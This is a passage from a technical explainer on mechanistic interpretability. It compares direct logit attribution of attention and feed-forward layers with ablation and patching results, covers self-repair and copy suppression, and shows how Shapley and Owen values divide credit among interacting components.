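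Bushnaq and colleagues also compute a version for connections whose positive and negative attributions cancel across the dataset. It replaces the target's activation with its absolute value before taking the derivative. Suppose the source contributes +1 on a token where the target's activation is +3, and −1 on a token where it is −3. The ordinary sum is 0, but the new version gives 2, because the source increased the size of the target's activation both times. If the source instead contributes +1 on both tokens, the ordinary sum is 2 and the new version gives 0. Attributions can therefore cancel in the new version too, although Bushnaq and colleagues describe it as measuring the total influence regardless of sign. Taking the absolute value of each token's attribution before adding would give 2 in both cases.

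## Family totals compared with interventions

The totals so far describe unaltered runs of the model. To measure a family's causal effect, a researcher has to change its output and run the model again. The result depends on what replaces the output and on which other components are allowed to change in response.

### What each intervention measures

*Ablation* replaces a component's output with something uninformative. *Activation patching* replaces it with the component's output on another prompt, usually one that differs from the original in one respect.

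| Intervention | Replacement | What the change in the output reflects |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation | A vector of zeros | Everything the component wrote, including any constant part |
| Mean ablation | Its average output over many prompts | What it wrote on this prompt beyond its usual output |
| Resample ablation | Its output on a random prompt | What it wrote for this prompt rather than for an unrelated one |
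| Activation patching | Its output on a matched prompt | Only what depends on the difference between the two prompts |

All four measure a total effect if everything after the component is recomputed, and a direct effect if the later components keep their recorded outputs. Patching also works in the opposite direction, where putting the component's original output into a run on the altered prompt shows whether that component is enough to restore the answer.

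The same kind of ablation can be mild on one prompt and extreme on another. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, measure this for neurons that help a model judge statements true or false. Suppose a neuron's activation is $a$ on a true statement and $a'$ on a matched false one, with midpoint $m$. Setting the neuron to a value $v$ gives it the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(v - m)}{a - a'},$$

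which is +1 for the original activation, −1 for the activation on the false statement, and 0 at the midpoint, where the neuron favours neither. If the activations are 6 and 2, zero ablation gives a dose of −2, so it pushes the neuron further towards "false" than the false statement does. If they are 5 and 4.5, zero ablation gives −19. Mean ablation with an average of 4 gives 0 for the first pair and −3 for the second. An average effect over many prompts therefore mixes interventions of very different strengths.

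### A family that only feeds another

Suppose either of two attention heads, A and B, can copy the information "in France" from "Paris" to the last position. A late feed-forward layer, M, adds 6 to the logit difference between "France" and "Italy" if one or both heads supply this information, and nothing if neither does. The heads' own outputs don't directly affect the logit difference.

Direct logit attribution gives M a term of 6 and attention a total of 0. But removing both heads lowers the logit difference from 6 to 0, because M's term depends on their output. The direct total for attention leaves out this indirect effect, so it doesn't show that the model needs attention to produce the answer.

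Removing the heads one at a time also misses it. If we remove either head, A or B, the other still supplies the content. Each removal has an effect of 0, so the two effects sum to 0.

### Self-repair

In this example, B was already copying the content before anyone removed A. In real models, later components often change what they write after a removal and make up for part of the loss, which is called *self-repair*. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues removed whole layers of Chinchilla 7B, a DeepMind model, on factual prompts and named the self-repair they saw the "Hydra effect".

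Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single heads on ordinary text instead. They define self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}_{\text{head}},$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the correct token's centred logit and $\text{DE}_{\text{head}}$ is what they call the head's direct effect, which is its component term with a frozen divisor. If removing a head with a term of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$.

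They used resample ablation on models from the Pythia and GPT-2 families and on Llama-7B, running most of the smaller models on a million tokens of text. For each head, they looked at the 2% of tokens where its term was largest, and they found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of each model. The repair was usually incomplete and varied widely between tokens, even for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's term, so removing a head that supported the correct token raised that token's logit. For one head in Pythia-410M with large terms, the size of the term had no clear relation to the effect of removing the head.

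Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation. Removing a head usually shortens the residual stream, which lowers its divisor. If the divisor falls by 2% and no later component changes its output, removing a head with a term of 0.5 lowers a logit of 10 by only 0.31. In a test of one last-layer head in Pythia-160M, on the tokens where its term was largest, the divisor fell in 91% of cases with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation.

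Rushing and Nanda put the normalisation's contribution at about 30%, but they caution against treating this figure as precise. They describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of the self-repair. They also limited each token's value to between 0 and 100% to keep a few extreme values from dominating the average. The divisor's effect also depends on the size of the quantity being explained, so the share could be much lower for a small logit difference.

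Feed-forward neurons supply another part of the repair. If a head raises a logit by 1 and a later neuron responds by lowering it by 0.7, removing the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. In Llama-7B, the neuron that repaired the most made up for at least 10% of one head's term in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved vary from token to token. In Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten for repairing a particular head on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

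### Copy suppression

Some attention heads respond to earlier heads in the same way. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains one of them, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 Small. When earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends back to that token and lowers its logit. For example, after "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers may predict "love" again. The head lowers the logit for "love", which makes "war" more likely. When McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head did except this suppression, they preserved 76.9% of its direct effect on the model's predictions on web text.

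They also tested the head's role in self-repair on prompts where the model has to name a person. In one example, John and Mary go to a shop, and the model has to name the person Mary hands something to. Three heads copy "John" to the output, and two others, including head 7 in layer 10, suppress it. Removing the three copying heads left the two suppressing heads with less to suppress, and the resulting change in those two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

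A suppressing head's negative term is partly a response to other heads' positive terms. Suppose copying heads contribute +3 to a logit difference and a suppressing head contributes −1 in response. Removing the copying heads lowers the difference by 2, not the 3 their terms predict, because the suppression disappears with them. The attention total of +2 correctly predicts the effect of removing all these heads, because the suppression happens within the same family. If a feed-forward neuron did the suppressing instead, the attention total would be +3, but removing the attention heads would still lower the difference by only 2.

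### Do later components switch on?

The models in these early studies were mostly small, and all date from 2023 or before. Ahmad and colleagues tested four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters each, from the Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families. They wanted to find out whether later components switch on after an earlier one is removed or had been counteracting its signal all along.

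In each model, one or two neurons carried between 53% and 57% of the effect on the true-or-false verdict. Ahmad and colleagues varied the dose on these neurons and measured the contribution of each of 81 later units, such as single neurons. Between doses of +1 and −1, the contribution of most units $r$ followed a nearly straight line,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ differed reliably from zero for 68 units and was negative for 52 of them, so those 52 contributed more as the signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at intermediate doses with an $R^2$ between 0.65 and 0.91, depending on the model. The contribution of a unit that switched on only after a loss would have stayed flat at first and then risen.

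Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair releases opposition that was already present. The straight lines support the idea of a fixed response, but a negative slope doesn't always mean opposition. A unit with $\text{own}_r = 1.0$ and $\gamma_r = -0.4$ contributes +0.6 in the normal run and +1.0 at a dose of 0, so it supports the verdict throughout. The proportion of negative slopes may also not be typical, because the study selected units whose output vectors promote or suppress words related to truth and falsehood.

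They attribute at most 4.5% of the response to renormalisation. This doesn't contradict the earlier figure of about 30%, because they measured a different quantity. They also moved the neurons towards their values for the opposite verdict, which doesn't necessarily shorten the residual stream the way removing a head does.

### Repair in smaller and larger models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compare the sum of component terms directly with the effect of removal. They remove heads that retrieve the correct name in prompts like the one about John and Mary, and account for the fall in the logit difference as

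$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$H$ is the actual fall, and $D$, the sum of the removed heads' terms, is the fall that direct attribution predicts. $R$ is the weakening of copy suppression, $B$ is the net change in all other heads and feed-forward layers, and $N$ is the effect of the final normalisation. Removing the ten strongest retrieval heads from GPT-2 XL led to 0.97 logits of repair. $B$ accounted for 0.51 of this and $R$ for 0.32, leaving about 0.14 for $N$.

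The table compares the smallest and largest of six Pythia models, with enough heads removed from each to make $D$ equal to 0.5.

| | Pythia-410M | Pythia-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Fall predicted by the heads' terms | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Actual change in the logit difference | +0.05 | −0.38 |
| Share of $D$ left after suppression weakens | 27% | Nearly 90% |
| Suppression in the unaltered run | 1.1 logits | 0.2 logits |

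In the small model, removing heads with a combined term of 0.5 slightly raised the logit difference on average, so those heads were unnecessary. In the large model, removal produced about three quarters of the predicted fall. One reason for the difference is that the small model had more suppression to release. Another is that the other attention heads responded less in the large model. In a separate test with $D$ near 0.8, those other heads made up for about 80% of the fall that remained after suppression weakened in Pythia-410M, but only about 9% in Pythia-12B.

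Repair also occurs when heads are damaged but still run. Gupta and colleagues stored the weights of ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M at 4 bits per number, using a deliberately poor calibration. The heads' terms fell by 1.70, but the logit difference fell by only 0.54.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) appears to find the opposite trend in GPT-2. It measures how much models gain when a block of random tokens is repeated, then removes the five heads that attend most strongly to the earlier copy. This eliminated between 3.6% and 63.7% of the gain, depending on the model. The losses were smallest in larger models, at 4.7% in GPT-2 Medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 Large, which the study interprets as stronger compensation. But GPT-2 Medium has 384 heads and GPT-2 Large has 720, so other heads may have produced most of the gain from the start. Gupta and colleagues avoid this problem by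 comparing models at the same $D$, although their result covers only one kind of task, and the Pythia models date from 2023.

### Why single effects don't add up

The *interaction* between two components measures how far their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects. If $E$ is the fall in the output when we remove a component or set, then

$$I_{AB} = E_{AB} - E_A - E_B.$$

The two heads that can replace each other have an interaction of $I_{AB} = 6 - 0 - 0 = 6$. The interaction between the pair of heads and the feed-forward layer is $6 - 6 - 6 = -6$, because removing either the pair or the layer destroys the whole effect. The sum of single effects is smaller than the joint effect when the interaction is positive and larger when it is negative.

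GPT-2 Small has backup heads for its copying heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) removed the three main copying heads. The logit difference between the two names fell only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the direct contribution of eight known backup heads rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When they held the backups at their original outputs, the logit difference fell by a further 0.57. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

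Gong and colleagues look for such backups by measuring how much a head's effect grows after the main heads are removed. This measure ranked a real backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score that uses only the original model. The researchers also prove that a completely inactive backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in the original run, so no list of individual scores from that run can reliably identify it.

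The method is less clearly successful outside the GPT-2 family. Of eight other models, adding the heads it selected to a partial circuit worked better than adding random heads in all eight, but better than simply adding the model's next-strongest heads of the same type in only five.

Interactions can also change during training. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) examined two heads in Pythia-14M that help distinguish the meanings of ambiguous words. At training step 2,000, removing both did much more damage than removing either alone. By the end of training, removing one did nearly as much damage as removing both.

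### Shapley and Owen values

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in game theory in 1953, divides a joint result among players whose contributions interact. Here the players are components. Start with all of them removed, restore them one at a time, and credit each with the change when it returns. A component's Shapley value is its average credit over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big).$$

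$N$ is the set of all $n$ components, and $v(S)$ is the output when only the components in $S$ are intact. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the components in $S$ come before $i$. The values add up to $v(N) - v(\emptyset)$, the difference between the full output and the output with every component removed.

The Owen value, which Guillermo Owen introduced in 1977, does the same for players in predefined groups, but uses only orders that keep each group together. In the example with heads A and B and feed-forward layer M, four of the six orders keep the heads together.

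| Order of restoring | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to M |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, M | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, A, M | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| M, A, B | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| M, B, A | 0 | 6 | 0 |
| A, M, B | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| B, M, A | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Shapley value (all six) | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Owen value (first four) | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 |

The heads' Shapley values add up to 2, and their Owen values add up to 3. Attention would also get 3 if we treated each family as a single player, because the 6 requires both attention and feed-forward, so each gets half.

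The gap between the two totals grows with the number of spare heads. If any one of 32 heads could supply the content, the feed-forward layer would get all the credit in every order except those where it comes first. The heads' Shapley values would add up to $6/33$, or about 0.18, although the output would depend on attention just as much as before. The Owen total would still be 3, so it is better to treat each family as a single player when the question is about families.

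Owen values depend on the grouping, though. If A and M belong to one layer and B to another, grouping by layer instead of by type gives values of 1.5 for A, 4.5 for M and 0 for B. B does exactly what A does, but its value is 0 because its group can't produce the answer alone and the other group can produce it without B.

Here is how each method divides the same behaviour:

| Method | Attention | Feed-forward | Sum |
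|---|---|---|---|
| Direct terms | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Effects of removing one component at a time | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Shapley values of components, added up | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Owen values, or families as players | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Effects of removing each whole family | 6 | 6 | 12 |

Four of the five rows add up to the correct total and still disagree about attention.

Computing Shapley values exactly takes many runs. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) points out that a complete causal account of $n$ components requires $2^n$ runs, one for every subset. Qwen3-4B has 1,188 heads and feed-forward layers, so researchers would have to estimate their Shapley values by sampling the orders in which components are added. Two families need only four runs. In both cases, some runs leave out most of the model, so the remaining components receive inputs unlike those in training. Those runs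 count towards the average even though their outputs may be close to meaningless.

### Removing a whole family

Removing all attention leaves the last position with access only to its own token, so the feed-forward layers can't use the rest of the prompt. Removing all feed-forward layers likewise changes the input to every later head. Large losses in both cases would show that the model needs both families, but not how much of the answer each supplied.

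Experiments on Kerce and Fox's two-stream model and Borobia and colleagues' hybrid models came close to this kind of test, but in most of their comparisons each removal also affected components outside the intended family. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* removed large groups of heads. In Pythia-2.8B, removing one group of 443 of the 1,024 heads eliminated 97.1% of the gain from repetition. Removing an equally large set chosen from the other heads eliminated only 2.9%, so the loss of nearly half the heads does not by itself explain the larger effect.

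But another control, with its heads spread over the layers in the same way as the original group's, destroyed 90.5%. It shared 222 heads with that group because many layers didn't have enough other heads to choose from, so the result doesn't show whether the particular heads or their layers matter more. This problem is worst for a whole family, because no other attention heads are left to serve as a control.

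In four of the models, the study also removed the group's five strongest heads and the rest separately. The separate effects added up to much more than the effect of removing the whole group. Heads within a family can therefore depend on one another, just as the feed-forward layer in the example depends on the heads.

### A benchmark of component scores

Researchers can also use interventions to judge a method's ranking of components. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller and colleagues released in 2025, keeps only the components that a method ranks highest and replaces the outputs of the others with those from a matched prompt. It then measures how much of the original logit difference survives:

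$$\text{faithfulness}(k) = \frac{d_k - d_0}{d_{\text{all}} - d_0},$$

where $d_k$ is the logit difference with the top $k$ components intact. The main score is the area under this curve as the proportion of intact components rises to 100%. The benchmark covers 12 combinations of model and task, using GPT-2 Small, Qwen2.5-0.5B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B.

Arora and colleagues train a ranking for this kind of test. At each training step, their method picks a random $k$, leaves roughly the top $k$ components intact, and blends the others towards their outputs on the matched prompt. It then adjusts the scores to preserve the original answer. The same ranking has to work for every $k$, so each smaller set fits inside the larger ones. They report an average score of 5.6 on the benchmark's secret test set, compared with 1.95 for the runner-up. This ranking and result are for connections between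 components rather than the components themselves, but the method also outperformed every baseline they tested on components.

A set of components that exactly matched the full model at every size would score about 1, so a score of 5.6 doesn't mean a more accurate reproduction of the model. Higher scores mean that the selected components favour the answer more strongly than the full model does, probably because they exclude components that reduce the model's preference for it, such as suppressing heads. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that the measure has no upper limit. They add a second measure of whether the model still prefers the correct answer, with more weight given to small sets. On that measure, their method is ahead of integrated gradients or close behind, depending on the kind of component.

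Gradient methods that performed poorly on the benchmark ranked attention heads much as the Matryoshka method did, but ranked feed-forward layers very differently. The better methods, including AttnLRP and direct interventions, agreed more closely with the Matryoshka method on both. A feed-forward total from a simple gradient method therefore needs more checking than an attention total from the same method.

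Summing the Matryoshka scores doesn't give meaningful family totals, because only the order of the scores matters. Adding 1 to every score leaves the ranking unchanged, but in a model like Qwen3-4B it adds 1,152 to the attention total and 36 to the feed-forward total.

### Before reading a total as a cause

Suppose direct attribution gives attention +4 and feed-forward +2 out of a logit difference of 6, and someone wants to claim that attention caused two thirds of the answer. A useful first step is to test the code by setting all attention outputs to zero while holding every other component and the divisor at their recorded values. The difference must fall by exactly 4.

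Next, we replace attention's outputs with those from a matched prompt instead of zeros, and let everything after each change recompute. The predicted fall is no longer 4, because that total includes anything attention would write on both prompts. If attention's total is +1 when we compute it from the matched prompt's outputs with the original divisor, the predicted fall is 4 − 1 = 3. A much larger fall means that feed-forward layers depended on attention's original outputs. A much smaller fall means that something compensated, and the changes in the other components' terms show where.

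The same test should be repeated for feed-forward, followed by a run that replaces both families. If the two separate falls don't add up to the joint fall, the families interact, and neither fall is a share of the answer. These three runs and the original are also the four needed to calculate Shapley values with the two families as players.

Finally, the result should hold for a second type of replacement and for most individual prompts, since an average can hide that a family matters on some prompts and does nothing on others. If it doesn't hold, the total of +4 still describes what attention wrote, but the evidence doesn't support the claim that attention caused two thirds of the answer.
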